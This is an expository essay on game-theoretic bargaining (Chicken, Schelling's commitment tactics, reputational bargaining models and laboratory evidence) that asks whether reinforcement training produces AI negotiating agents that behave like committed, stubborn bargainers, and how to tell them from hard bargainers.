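# Whether training selects AI agents that behave like committed, stubborn bargainers

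## Bargaining, commitment and training: the background

In bargaining, two parties who would both gain from an agreement negotiate how to divide the gain. For example, a buyer and a seller may haggle over a price, or a union and an employer over a wage. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a bargainer who cannot give way often gets more than one who can. But when two such bargainers make incompatible demands, both get nothing.

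The puzzle matters for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, because developers can teach them to negotiate through trial and reward instead of writing out every rule. This training might produce agents that adjust to whomever they face, or agents that stick to one demand and leave others to adjust.

### A demand game over ten dollars

Two players have ten dollars to share. Each writes down an amount without seeing the other's. If the two amounts total ten dollars or less, each player gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing.

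The *surplus* is what the two parties gain together by agreeing rather than not agreeing. Here it is ten dollars, because each player's *disagreement payoff*, the amount a player has if the talks fail, is zero. Disagreement payoffs can also be positive, as in the game Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) study in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. Two people divide 12 euros, and if they fail to agree, one keeps 2 euros and the other gets nothing. The surplus is therefore 10 euros, the 12 they can divide minus the 2 that one of them would have anyway.

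A player's *best reply* is the choice that earns the most against a given choice by the other player. Against a demand for 4 dollars, the best reply is to demand 6, because demanding 7 prevents a deal and demanding 5 earns a dollar less. The Nash equilibrium, the central idea of game theory, builds on best replies. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains it as a prediction of what every player will do in which each player's strategy earns that player the most, given the strategies predicted for the others.

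The demand game has many equilibria. Any two demands that add up to exactly ten dollars form one, such as 5 and 5, 8 and 2, or 1 and 9. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand all ten and get nothing, since neither could earn anything by asking for less. Equilibrium alone therefore doesn't determine who gets the larger part.

If one player writes "8" in ink and shows it to the other, who still has a blank sheet, the other's best reply is 2 and the first player gets 8. If both write "8" in ink before seeing the other's demand, the demands total 16, more than the 10 available, and both get nothing. Dividing every amount by ten makes the arithmetic easier. The surplus becomes 1, and a demand for 8 dollars becomes a demand for 0.8 of the surplus.

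### Chicken

The game of Chicken reduces the same conflict to two choices. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The best outcome for each driver is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is a crash. In the ten-dollar setting, going straight means insisting on 8 dollars, and swerving means yielding to whatever the other asks. If both players yield, they split the money evenly. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first.

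| | Column player insists on 8 | Column player yields |
|---|---|---|
| Row player insists on 8 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Row player yields | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

A player's best reply is to yield if the other insists, getting 2 instead of 0, and to insist if the other yields, getting 8 instead of 5. So there are two equilibria in which one player insists and the other yields, and they differ only in which player gets 8 and which gets 2.

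In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Suppose each insists with probability *q*. Insisting then earns 8(1 − *q*) on average, and yielding earns 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 0.6. Each player then earns 3.20 dollars on average, compared with 5 if both yielded, and in 36 percent of encounters both insist and earn nothing.

Myerson describes a game closely related to Chicken, but with harsher payoffs. Two people can each claim an asset worth *V* or defer. A lone claimant gets the asset, two claimants fight and each lose *c*, and anyone who defers gets zero. In the random equilibrium, each claims with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). If *V* is 99 and *c* is 1, each claims 99 times in 100, and on average the losses from fights cancel the gains from claiming alone. Myerson interprets the two lopsided equilibria, in which one person claims and the other defers, as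 ownership. If everyone expects the first person to claim and the second to defer, both do best to act as expected, and nobody fights. The payoffs don't determine who is expected to claim, but that expectation can come from custom or history.

### The advantage of having fewer options

Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a lecture on applied game theory, points out that more options are always better for someone deciding alone, leaving aside the difficulty of choosing among them. Against an opponent, having fewer options can help. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, but wins if the other driver sees this.

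The classic account of this is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which asks how a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars could persuade the seller that 16,000 is the limit. Just saying so would not work, because the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. Schelling's answer is that the buyer can make the limit real by placing a binding, recorded bet with a third party that the price will not exceed 16,000, and forfeiting 5,000 if it does. Any price above 16,000 would then cost the buyer more than 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The buyer will therefore walk away from any higher price, and the seller can take 16,000 or keep the house.

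For the tactic to work, the seller has to learn of the bet. A commitment that the other side never hears of is, in Schelling's terms, a needless surrender of flexibility. The seller also has to believe that the bet will hold, and Schelling notes that the seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to have it called off. Collins calls these two requirements observability and irreversibility in the course notes *Strategic moves and commitment*. Finally, the seller must still be able to respond. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance", for the last moment when someone could have prevented a collision. The committed party leaves that chance to the other side. If the other side has no such chance, because it has already bound itself or because the demand exceeds what it can give, the commitment leads only to breakdown.

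Schelling illustrates breakdown with two people who bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when they sign it, but the other person learns of it only on delivery. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. Where the first binding offer wins, each also has a reason to hurry, and this incentive underlies what later writers call a commitment race.

A party that can see what the other has done can gain by waiting. In one version of Chlaß and Miettinen's game, both players may commit at the same moment, and then one of them, the proposer, makes a final offer. The proposer never gains by committing to more than the 2 euros it has anyway. If it stays uncommitted, it can see the other player's commitment, offer exactly that much and keep the rest. If it commits, it does so without seeing the other player's demand, and the two demands may be incompatible.

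The *leader's payoff*, or Stackelberg payoff, is what an agent earns when it commits to a strategy first and the other agent gives its best reply. The second name comes from a model of two competing firms, described in Heifetz's *Commitment* (2012). One firm decides how much to produce, and the other sees this before making its own decision, so the leader in effect picks the combination of quantities that suits it best. In the Chicken table, the leader's payoff is 8. In the ten-dollar game with whole-dollar demands, it is 9, because the follower prefers 1 to nothing, but it is 10 if the follower agrees even when it gains nothing either way.

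Most bargaining lasts longer than one exchange of demands, so *patience* also matters. Economists measure it by a discount rate *r*, the rate at which a payoff loses value to someone who has to wait for it. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) writes the value today of a share *x* received at time *t* as *x*e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. A bargainer who can have 5 dollars now or 8 dollars in ten days settles at a rate of 0.05 a day, because the 8 dollars are worth about 4.85 today. At 0.01 a day they are worth about 7.24, and the bargainer holds out. This second bargainer is patient but not committed, because it holds out only while waiting is worth more than settling.

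All the commitments described so far are deliberate acts. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen 2022) defines pre-commitment as an explicit choice to restrict one's own future actions. But a bargainer can also be inflexible without having chosen to be. Schelling observes that a sophisticated negotiator may have trouble seeming as obstinate as someone who truly is. A *committed type* is an agent that keeps to one demand whatever the other side does, even when giving way would earn it more. A *responsive agent* works out what the other side will insist on and chooses the best reply. Fanning and Wolitzky survey reputation models, which assume a small chance of meeting a committed type and predict how everyone else behaves as a result. The origin of committed types is a separate question, and for AI agents the obvious place to look is training.

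### How training shapes an agent

An AI agent acts according to a *policy*, a rule that uses what the agent has seen so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. The policy depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and a large language model has billions of them. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the agent did, such as the dollars it obtained in a negotiation. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the reward.

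A *policy gradient* method conducts this search by changing the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The ten-dollar game is small enough to show how. Suppose that the agent can demand 5, 6 or 7 dollars, and that it keeps a score for each demand, with a higher score meaning a higher probability (the usual recipe makes the probability proportional to e raised to the score). For such an agent the gradient is

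push on a demand's score = probability of the demand × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the opponent always demands 4 and the agent starts by demanding 5, 6 and 7 a third of the time each. These demands earn 5, 6 and 0 dollars respectively, about 3.67 on average. The pushes are then +0.44 for demanding 5, +0.78 for demanding 6 and −1.22 for demanding 7. The training program adds a small fraction of each push to the matching score, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. Over many rounds, nearly all the probability moves to 6. With a real agent, the rewards are not known beforehand, so the program estimates the pushes from negotiations the agent plays, making whatever did better than average a little more likely.

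This agent ends up demanding 6 every time, and an onlooker might call it stubborn. But we don't know whether it would still demand 6 from an opponent who visibly insisted on 7, because it never met such an opponent and its rewards didn't depend on what it would do against one.

What an agent learns therefore depends on its opponents, which developers can choose in several ways. The simplest is to use a *fixed opponent*, whose policy does not change from one negotiation to the next. It may still react within a negotiation, for instance by lowering its demand after a refusal.

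In *self-play*, an agent trains against a current or earlier copy of itself, so every change to the agent eventually changes its opponent too. A demand for 6 dollars earns 6 against a copy that asks for 4, but nothing once the copy also asks for 6.

*Population training* puts many agents together. They meet one another, and the training program copies the successful ones or trains them further. How well a way of bargaining does then depends on how common the other ways are. The standard mathematical model of such selection is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to that share and to the margin by which its payoff exceeds the population's average:

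d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*w* − *w̄*)

Here *p* is the strategy's share, *w* its average payoff and *w̄* the average payoff over the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also divides the right-hand side by *w̄*, which affects how fast the share changes but not in which direction. In a population playing Chicken, split evenly between insisting and yielding, insisting earns $4 on average and yielding earns $3.50. The population average is $3.75, so the share of insisters grows at a rate of 0.5 × (4 − 3.75) = 0.125.

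The right-hand side has the same form as the policy gradient above, with population shares in place of a single agent's probabilities. But the two processes are not interchangeable, because the gradient acts on scores and replicator dynamics acts on the shares themselves. Replicator dynamics also doesn't require anyone to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1998 result by Schlag that the same equation follows if each player looks at one other player at random and, when that player earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. If *p* is zero, however, it stays at zero, so selection alone can spread or remove stubborn bargainers but cannot introduce them.

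### The question in two parts

Training may discourage commitment. If an agent and its opponent both insist on 8 dollars, the agent gets nothing, whereas giving way would have earned it 2. A training method that reinforces whatever earns more should therefore teach the agent to give way. But Schelling's argument suggests that training could also favor stubbornness. If the opponent has learned, perhaps through its own training, that the agent never gives way, its best response is to leave the agent the 8 dollars, which is 6 more than the agent would have earned by giving way. This requires an opponent that can detect the stubbornness and respond to it, and training set-ups differ in how far they allow this.

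An AI agent can have fixed parameters and still bargain flexibly. One of Schelling's examples of commitment is a buyer's agent with orders to pay 16,000 dollars and no more, from a board of directors that cannot meet again for months. An AI agent whose training has ended looks similar, since nothing in the negotiation will change its parameters. But those parameters may encode a flexible policy, such as "find out the other side's limit and accept it", which makes the agent concede all the time even though it cannot change the policy.

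The other part of the question is whether the agents that meet after training fail to agree because of commitment. Two relevant measurements are the *deal rate*, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement, and the *surplus share*, which is the part of the surplus that one side gets when there is a deal. A low deal rate does not by itself show commitment. In the random equilibrium of Chicken, 36 percent of encounters fail, although both players are choosing best replies and neither is a committed type. Agents trained separately may also have learned different customs about who should yield, and fail to agree for that reason alone. Commitment also does not always lower the deal rate. For example, two agents that will accept no less than 5 dollars, and ask for no more, agree every time.

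## What a small chance of commitment does to a bargain

Schelling's house buyer can show the seller a recorded bet. Most bargainers have no such proof of commitment, so the other side has to judge from their behavior whether they will ever give way. Game theorists model this by assuming that each player has a small probability, the *prior*, of being a committed type and is otherwise *flexible*, meaning that it gives way whenever doing so benefits it. A player's *reputation* is the probability the other side assigns to its being committed, given its behavior so far. Reputation starts at the prior and rises as the player holds out, so a flexible player may hold out just to pass for a committed one.

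### Opponents who come only once

This line of work began with a puzzle about a chain store, which Wolitzky (2024) describes in *Lecture 9*, a set of slides for an MIT course. Competitors decide one after another whether to enter the chain's market. If one enters, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or accommodate the newcomer. The chain has no reason to fight the last competitor, because nobody is left to deter. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happens, so fighting the one before it would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor. So every competitor should enter, and the chain should never fight. But a competitor who had just watched the chain fight a hundred entrants in a row seems unlikely to reason this way.

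In 1982 the economists Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts proposed a solution. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain always fights, they stay out until the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds does not grow with the length of the game. But the result depends on which committed type one adds, because a small chance that the chain always accommodates would not change the outcome.

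In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) turned the idea into a general theorem. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen all the earlier rounds. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always uses the action it would most like to commit to. Then its payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the leader's payoff as it becomes more patient.

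The proof works by counting surprises. Take the Chicken table from the previous section, and let a long-lived player insist on 8 dollars every time, against a new opponent each round. As in that game's random equilibrium, insisting and yielding pay an opponent equally when the chance of insistence is 0.6, and above 0.6 yielding pays more. Any opponent who stands firm must therefore have put that chance at 0.6 or less. When the long-lived player insists after all, later opponents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. A committed type was certain to insist, so the rule here is

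new reputation = old reputation / probability that opponents gave to insistence

Each surprise multiplies the reputation by at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Starting from 1 percent, nine surprises take it to about 99 percent. A tenth would take it past 100 percent, which is impossible, so at most nine opponents stand firm. Over a thousand rounds, the player therefore earns 8 dollars in at least 991 of them, for a total of at least 7,928 dollars, or about 7.93 a round.

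In general the number of surprises is at most log(prior)/log(*q*), where *q* is the probability of insistence above which opponents yield. With a prior of 0.01 percent, the limit is 18. If opponents are a hundred times more doubtful at the start, the limit on the surprises needed to build a reputation only doubles.

A flexible player could always copy a committed type's behavior, so in equilibrium it earns at least what copying would bring. Opponents yield once they expect it to insist, whether or not they believe it is really committed. Adding other committed types to the prior doesn't lower this minimum.

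The theorem needs opponents who care only about their own round. An opponent who will be around for a long time can suspect that the player will insist only until somebody yields, and then do something worse. Wolitzky explains that insisting can't disprove this, because an opponent who never yields never finds out what would have followed. Two equally patient players, each with a reputation to build, can do very badly. Cripps and Thomas analyzed a game in 1997 in which both players gain only if they choose the same action, and each has a small chance of being committed to that action. Some equilibria still leave both with almost nothing.

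Noisy signals can also undermine a reputation for commitment. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed that when opponents see only imperfect signals of the player's actions, a flexible player eventually starts to exploit its reputation, and in the long run opponents learn that it is flexible. Vong's *The fragility of reputation effects* (2026) considers opponents who are slightly too reluctant to attribute the signals they see to commitment. Even a vanishingly small error of this kind can leave the patient player with no more than it could have earned if no committed types were possible.

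### A bargainer who may be committed

The theorem for short-lived opponents runs into difficulty when both sides stay until the end, as they usually do in bargaining. But accepting an offer ends the negotiation, so a side that yields doesn't have to worry about how the other will behave afterward.

Roger Myerson used this idea in a 1991 textbook argument that Fanning and Wolitzky reconstruct. Two players take turns making offers. The first may be committed to a share of, say, 0.7, and the second is certainly flexible. Myerson showed that if both are patient, the first player gets almost 0.7. This holds however small the prior probability of commitment is, and whichever player is less patient.

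The second player can have 0.3 at any time by accepting. It will wait only if it thinks the first player is likely to drop the demand soon. Each time the first player keeps the demand, its reputation for being committed rises, so there must be some date by which the second player gives in.

Just before this date, a flexible first player can get 0.7 by holding out a little longer, so it won't settle for much less, and the second player can hope for barely more than 0.3. Refusing 0.3 therefore makes sense only if the first player is very likely to back down almost at once. If it doesn't, the same reasoning applies to the shorter time that remains, and so on. Each time the first player fails to back down, the probability that it is flexible falls sharply, and after a limited number of times it reaches zero. The final date therefore can't be far away, and when offers can follow each other quickly,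 it is almost immediate.

So a player who has shown itself to be flexible, facing one who has not, might as well concede immediately.

### When either side may be committed

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extended the analysis to two players, A and B, who may each be committed. They divide a surplus of 1, and their committed types demand shares *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub>, which add up to more than 1. The prior probabilities that A and B are committed are *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub>, and their discount rates are *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>.

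A flexible player begins by making the committed type's demand. By Myerson's argument, any other offer would reveal that the player is flexible and amount to conceding. The player then only has to decide when to concede by accepting 1 minus the other's demand. The negotiation becomes a *war of attrition*, in which each side waits for the other to give way, even though delay makes any deal worth less to it. Abreu and Gul prove that the order and timing of offers do not matter, as long as both players can make them often.

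Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a player concedes by time *t*. Only flexible players concede, so the reputation of one who still holds out at time *t* is

reputation at time *t* = *z* / (1 − *F*(*t*))

Consider a player who starts with a 1 percent probability of being committed and has a 90 percent chance of conceding by a given time. If the player hasn't conceded by then, their reputation, meaning the probability that they are committed, has risen to 10 percent.

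The next step is to find how fast each side concedes. During the contest both must be willing to wait and also willing to concede, because a player who strictly preferred one would do only that. Suppose A waits for one more short moment. It loses interest on the share it could have had, at the rate *r*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>B</sub>). In return it may see B concede, which would raise its share from 1 − *a*<sub>B</sub> to *a*<sub>A</sub>, a gain of *a*<sub>A</sub> + *a*<sub>B</sub> − 1. If B concedes at the rate λ<sub>B</sub>, the cost and the benefit balance when

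λ<sub>B</sub> = *r*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>B</sub>) / (*a*<sub>A</sub> + *a*<sub>B</sub> − 1)

Swapping A and B gives λ<sub>A</sub>. Each player's impatience determines how fast the *other* concedes, because a more impatient player will keep waiting only if the other is more likely to concede soon.

Suppose that both players discount at a rate of 0.1 a day, that A asks for 0.6 and B for 0.7, and that each has a 1 percent chance of being committed. A can have 0.3 now, so it loses 0.03 a day by waiting. It gains 0.3 if B gives in, so B must concede at a rate of 0.1 a day. B can have 0.4 now, so it loses 0.04 a day by waiting. It also gains 0.3 if A gives in, so A must concede at a rate of about 0.133 a day. The player with the smaller demand concedes faster, so its reputation for being committed also grows faster. Holding out is stronger evidence of commitment when a flexible player would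 probably have given in by then.

If neither player concedes at the very start, each reputation grows as *z*e<sup>λ*t*</sup> and reaches 1 at time −ln(*z*)/λ, which is 34.5 days for A and 46.1 days for B. But in equilibrium the two reputations must reach 1 at the same moment. If A's reached 1 first, a flexible B would be certain that A will never yield and would concede immediately. A flexible A would expect this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so A's reputation would not have reached 1.

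The slower side therefore needs a head start, and it can get one only by conceding at time zero with some probability. If it then turns out not to have conceded, its reputation jumps. Both players cannot do this at once, because either would rather wait an instant to see whether the other concedes first. In the example B has to concede at time zero with probability

1 − *z*<sub>B</sub>e<sup>λ<sub>B</sub> × 34.5</sup> = 1 − 0.01 × 31.6 ≈ 0.68

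When B doesn't concede, its reputation jumps from 1 percent to 3.2 percent, and the two then rise to 100 percent together.

| Day | Reputation of A, who asks 0.6 | Reputation of B, who asks 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, once B has not conceded | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| 30 | 54.6% | 63.5% |
| 34.5 | 100% | 100% |

Very few contests get that far. While both sides are still waiting, their combined rate of giving in is 0.233 a day, so half of the contests that start are over in about three days.

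A flexible A gets 0.6 if B concedes immediately. Otherwise it expects 0.3, because it is then indifferent between waiting and accepting that share. Its overall expected payoff is 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.505. A flexible B is willing to concede at time zero, so it expects the 0.40 it would get by conceding. Together, they lose almost a tenth of the surplus. A contest starts 32 percent of the time, and waiting then destroys 0.3 of the surplus on average, which is exactly the amount by which the two demands overlap.

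### Why modest demands win and delay disappears

When both players have the same prior *z*, the probability that B concedes at once simplifies to 1 − *z*<sup>1 − λ<sub>B</sub>/λ<sub>A</sub></sup>. In the example, λ<sub>B</sub>/λ<sub>A</sub> is 0.75, so the exponent is 0.25.

| Chance that each player is committed | B concedes at once | A's payoff | B's payoff | Surplus lost to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
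| 1 in 100 | 0.68 | 0.505 | 0.40 | 0.095 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.99 | 0.597 | 0.40 | 0.003 |

So as committed types become rarer, A gets closer to its full demand and there is less delay. A reputation that starts lower takes longer to reach 1, and the extra time favors A, whose reputation grows faster. B then needs a bigger head start, which it can get only by being more likely to concede at the outset, and in the limit a flexible B concedes immediately.

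How quickly this happens depends on the gap between the demands. If B asks for 0.61 instead of 0.7, it concedes at once with a probability of only 0.11 when one player in a hundred is committed, and 0.21 when one in 10,000 is. Waiting still destroys about 0.17 of the surplus in the second case. The limit is therefore a poor guide to bargaining when the demands are nearly equal.

When the two sides are exactly alike, making committed types rarer doesn't shorten the delay. If both ask for 0.7 and have the same patience and the same prior probability of being committed, neither builds a reputation for commitment faster than the other. Neither therefore concedes at time zero, and each expects 0.3, however rare committed types are. The remaining 0.4 of the surplus is lost to delay, even though negotiations fail only when both sides are committed. With a prior of 1 percent, that happens once in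 10,000 negotiations, so 99.99 percent still end in a deal.

Abreu and Gul regard such ties as exceptional, because the loss disappears if the two concession rates differ at all. That seems fair for people, but two copies of the same trained agent in mirror-image roles always tie, because their concession rates are identical.

Flexible players can often choose which committed type to imitate. In Abreu and Gul's full model, there are several possible committed demands, and the players announce theirs one after the other before the waiting begins. The more flexible players make a given demand, the less likely it is that someone making it is committed. Suppose that 1 percent of players are committed and half of these ask for 0.7. If 40 percent of flexible players also ask for 0.7, a player who makes this demand has about a 1.25 percent chance of being committed. If all flexible players do so,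 the chance drops to about 0.5 percent. This effect pushes flexible players to spread out over several demands. It also gives the model essentially one equilibrium, whereas most bargaining models with private information have many.

It also favors moderation. Between equally patient players, one who asks for half concedes faster than anyone who asks for more, and so wins every race when committed types are rare. More generally, player A can secure a share of about *r*<sub>B</sub>/(*r*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>) if some committed type makes a demand close to it. This share does not depend on how common the various committed types are. If A discounts at 0.05 a day and B at 0.1, A can secure two thirds. Ariel Rubinstein derived the same division in 1982 for players who take turns making frequent offers and know everything about each other.

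The tie between identical players leaves a smaller loss than before. Abreu and Gul discuss a symmetric model by Compte and Jehiel in which, when committed types are rare, flexible players imitate only the lowest committed demand above one half. If that demand is 0.55, the players together lose a tenth of the surplus by waiting.

### Who chooses the committed demand

In Abreu and Gul's model, a committed type has a fixed demand from the start and makes no decisions. In Shinsuke Kambe's version, as described by Fanning and Wolitzky, everyone starts out flexible and chooses a demand, and each player then becomes bound to it with a known probability. A politician who makes a public promise and then finds it impossible to take back is in roughly this position.

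In Kambe's model players choose demands that add up to exactly 1 and put them level in the race, and they agree immediately. A player who asked for more would fall behind and have to concede, and one who asked for less would give money away. The two conditions together fix A's share:

*a*<sub>A</sub> = *r*<sub>B</sub> ln *z*<sub>B</sub> / (*r*<sub>A</sub> ln *z*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub> ln *z*<sub>B</sub>)

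If A and B are equally patient, and A becomes bound with a probability of 10 percent and B with a probability of 1 percent, A gets two thirds. As both probabilities fall to zero together, the shares approach those of Abreu and Gul. The two sides agree without delay even when commitment is common, because neither is already bound to an incompatible demand when the talks open.

*Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) makes a change that looks just as small but leads to very different results. Its stubborn players know from the start that they will be unable to concede, and they choose their opening demands accordingly. Both sides announce their demands at the same time. When stubborn players are rare, the model has equilibria with almost any outcome, from an immediate even split to a delay so long that nearly all the value of a deal is lost.

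In one of her examples, a tenth of the players are stubborn, and everyone asks for either 1/3 or 4/5. Flexible players ask for 4/5 about 62 percent of the time, and stubborn players 77 percent of the time. The expected payoff is 0.371 for flexible players and 0.362 for stubborn ones. They would all do better if everyone asked for half, since each would then get 0.5. They don't switch because, in this equilibrium, players assume that anyone who makes an unexpected demand is flexible, and wait for that player to concede. Abreu and Gul's model avoids this problem because its committed types make their demands regardless of how others respond.

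In another of her equilibria, a high demand and a long delay are signs of a player who can give way, the reverse of the usual pattern. Half of the players are stubborn and ask for 1/3, while the flexible players ask for 4/5. A flexible player concedes at once to a stubborn one, but two flexible players hold out against each other. Stubborn players ask for less because they have more to lose from incompatible demands.

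How much this undermines the standard result depends on which other types of player might be present. Sanktjohanser shows that if there is also some chance of a player who automatically demands half, payoffs return to an even split as all the inflexible types become rare. If the only automatic type asks for more than half, many outcomes remain possible. She also finds that this range of outcomes depends on players sometimes ruling out that an unexpected demand came from a stubborn opponent. If they always allowed for some chance that it did, the only remaining equilibrium in which stubborn and flexible players behave alike would be the one where everyone asks for half.

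Abreu and Gul themselves point to a different weakness. If a type demands some share but would accept 80 percent of it, an offer of that 80 percent would end the bargaining with this type, while a flexible player might turn it down and bargain for more. Changing one's offer then no longer amounts to conceding, and the order in which the players make offers can matter again.

All of these models also assume that players correctly predict each other's strategies. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, drops this assumption and calculates the share of the surplus a bargainer can guarantee itself against a flexible opponent who acts sensibly on some set of beliefs. This share is 1/(1 − ln *z*), or about 0.18 for a prior of 1 percent and 0.10 for a prior of 0.01 percent. The bargainer secures it by announcing that it will demand this share plus compensation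 for any delay. A share of 0.18 is far less than half the surplus but large for a 1 percent chance of commitment, and the guaranteed share may be the more relevant figure for agents that have never learned an equilibrium together.

A reputation can also hurt a bargainer when it carries over between negotiations. In *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026), one central player bargains with two others at the same time, and every concession is public. The central player is either committed in both negotiations or flexible in both, so if it gives way in one, the other opponent learns that it is flexible. It never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and it does worse when its initial reputation lies between those of its opponents. In that case, the opponent with the weaker reputation gains. The loss remains even as the probability of commitment approaches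 zero. A company that uses a single trained agent in many negotiations would be in the central player's position if the other parties can tell each other how the agent behaved.

### What people do in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's model as a laboratory experiment. Two participants stated their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, a clock ran until one side conceded, and neither side could change its demand. In some sessions, participants did not know whether their opponent was another person or a computer that held to one fixed demand. In the control sessions, the opponent was always a person.

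Participants made the computer's demand more often when the computer might be present, so they understood that imitating a tough opponent is advantageous. Some instead opened with the low demand that was compatible with the computer's. But the size of the effects did not match the theory. Many participants still asked for an even split, aggressive demands were more common than predicted, and contests lasted longer than predicted.

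One explanation for the long contests is that some participants were already stubborn, so the share of committed players was higher than the share the experimenters had added. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an older experiment that suggests where this stubbornness might come from. In 1979 Roth and Malouf had pairs of people divide the chances of winning a prize. When the prize was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around two points: equal chances, and a 75 percent chance for the person with the smaller prize, which gives both the same expected money. Some pairs never agreed. When the prize was the same for both, everyone split the chances equally. People seem to commit to what they consider fair, and they fail to agree more often when a situation allows two ideas of fairness.

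The experiments also count against the model's prediction that a player who lowers its demand even slightly, and so reveals that it is flexible, will then give in completely. People in the laboratory made small concessions and kept bargaining.

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from eBay. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a 2020 study by Backus and colleagues of the site's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers and sellers haggle. Only about a third of those negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many ended with no sale, sometimes after a considerable delay. Some of the failed negotiations surely involved buyers who valued the item at less than the seller would accept, and those failures are not evidence of commitment. If every failure were instead between two committed bargainers, a failure rate of 25 percent would mean that half of all bargainers were committed, rather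 than a small fraction.

### Where the committed types come from

Embrey and colleagues could study imitation because they had programmed the stubborn opponent themselves. The theory also takes its committed types and their demands as given.

Fanning and Wolitzky put the origin of these types first among the field's open questions, and the answers they review are partial. Deepal Basak derives committed behavior from private limits. Some players are better off with no deal than with a share below a certain level, so they refuse such shares out of self-interest, and others imitate them. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that any committed behavior in a repeated game could be the sensible choice of a player with different payoffs and information, a result so general that it rules out no committed behavior. Abreu and Sethi let evolution select the types, and find that stubborn ones survive if being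 flexible itself slightly lowers a player's payoff.

Trained agents need not have private limits or ideas of fairness, although they may pick up similar ones from human writing. For them, the prior *z* depends on how often training produces an agent that holds to one demand, and on how often their opponents believe it does. The result is unusually sensitive to whether *z* is exactly zero. Lowering *z* from 1 percent to 0.01 percent moves A's payoff in the example only from 0.505 to 0.57, but at zero the reputational argument no longer applies. The size of the demand also matters. A rare agent that insists on half pushes flexible bargainers towards a quick, even split, while one that insists on 0.7 can leave two identical bargainers waiting until almost half of the surplus is gone.

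## How to tell a committed agent from a hard bargainer

Estimating how often training produces committed types requires a way to recognize them. The reputation models assume that such types exist, but a trained agent follows a policy that nobody wrote, and usually the only evidence of whether it is committed is its past behavior.

### A definition for trained agents

In a version of the ten-dollar game that lasts several rounds, the agent's *floor* at any point is the smallest amount it would accept. A trained agent is committed to a demand if its floor stays at that demand however long the other side resists, even when the agent has the information to see that giving way would raise its expected reward.

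The condition about reward matters because refusing is often sensible. Suppose an agent demands 7 dollars, the other side offers 3, and only one round remains. Refusing earns 7 dollars if the other side gives way and nothing otherwise, so it is better than accepting when the chance of the other side giving way is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. An agent that refuses when the chance is 60 percent is bargaining well. An agent that still refuses when the chance is 5 percent gives up 2.65 dollars on average, and the term "committed" is meant for this behavior.

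The definition refers to the reward used in training because the developer knows what was rewarded, while nobody can be sure what a trained agent's choices aim at, if anything.

Trained policies also rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero. An agent that has a 1 percent chance of conceding in each round, whatever the other side does, has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without conceding. Its opponents in a ten-round negotiation might as well treat it as committed, but over a thousand rounds it would almost certainly concede. So a claim that an agent is committed should state how many rounds it held out and how much reward it gave up by holding out.

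### Agents that only look committed

A *hard bargainer* opens high and concedes slowly, but does concede when holding out no longer helps it. Designers of negotiation software distinguish "Boulware" agents, which concede late, from "Hardliners", which do not concede. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a program for negotiation tournaments. Near the deadline, the program makes large concessions to a Boulware opponent but none to a Hardliner, which would lose more than the program if they reached no deal.

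A *bluffer* announces a final offer and later accepts less.

An agent may also have a high *reservation price*, the worst price at which a deal is still better than no deal. A seller whose goods cost 7 dollars to make refuses 3 dollars because it would lose 4 dollars on the sale. Some refusals by language models have the same explanation. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent holds money and another tries to talk it into handing some over. The holder gives nothing in 47 percent of games, but giving would only have made it poorer, so its refusal is not a sign of commitment.

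A *spiteful* agent counts the other side's gain as a loss. If it counts each dollar the other side gets as a loss of 50 cents, then getting 3 dollars out of 10 is worth 3 − 3.50, or −0.50, and the agent prefers no deal. It refuses any share below about 3.33 dollars.

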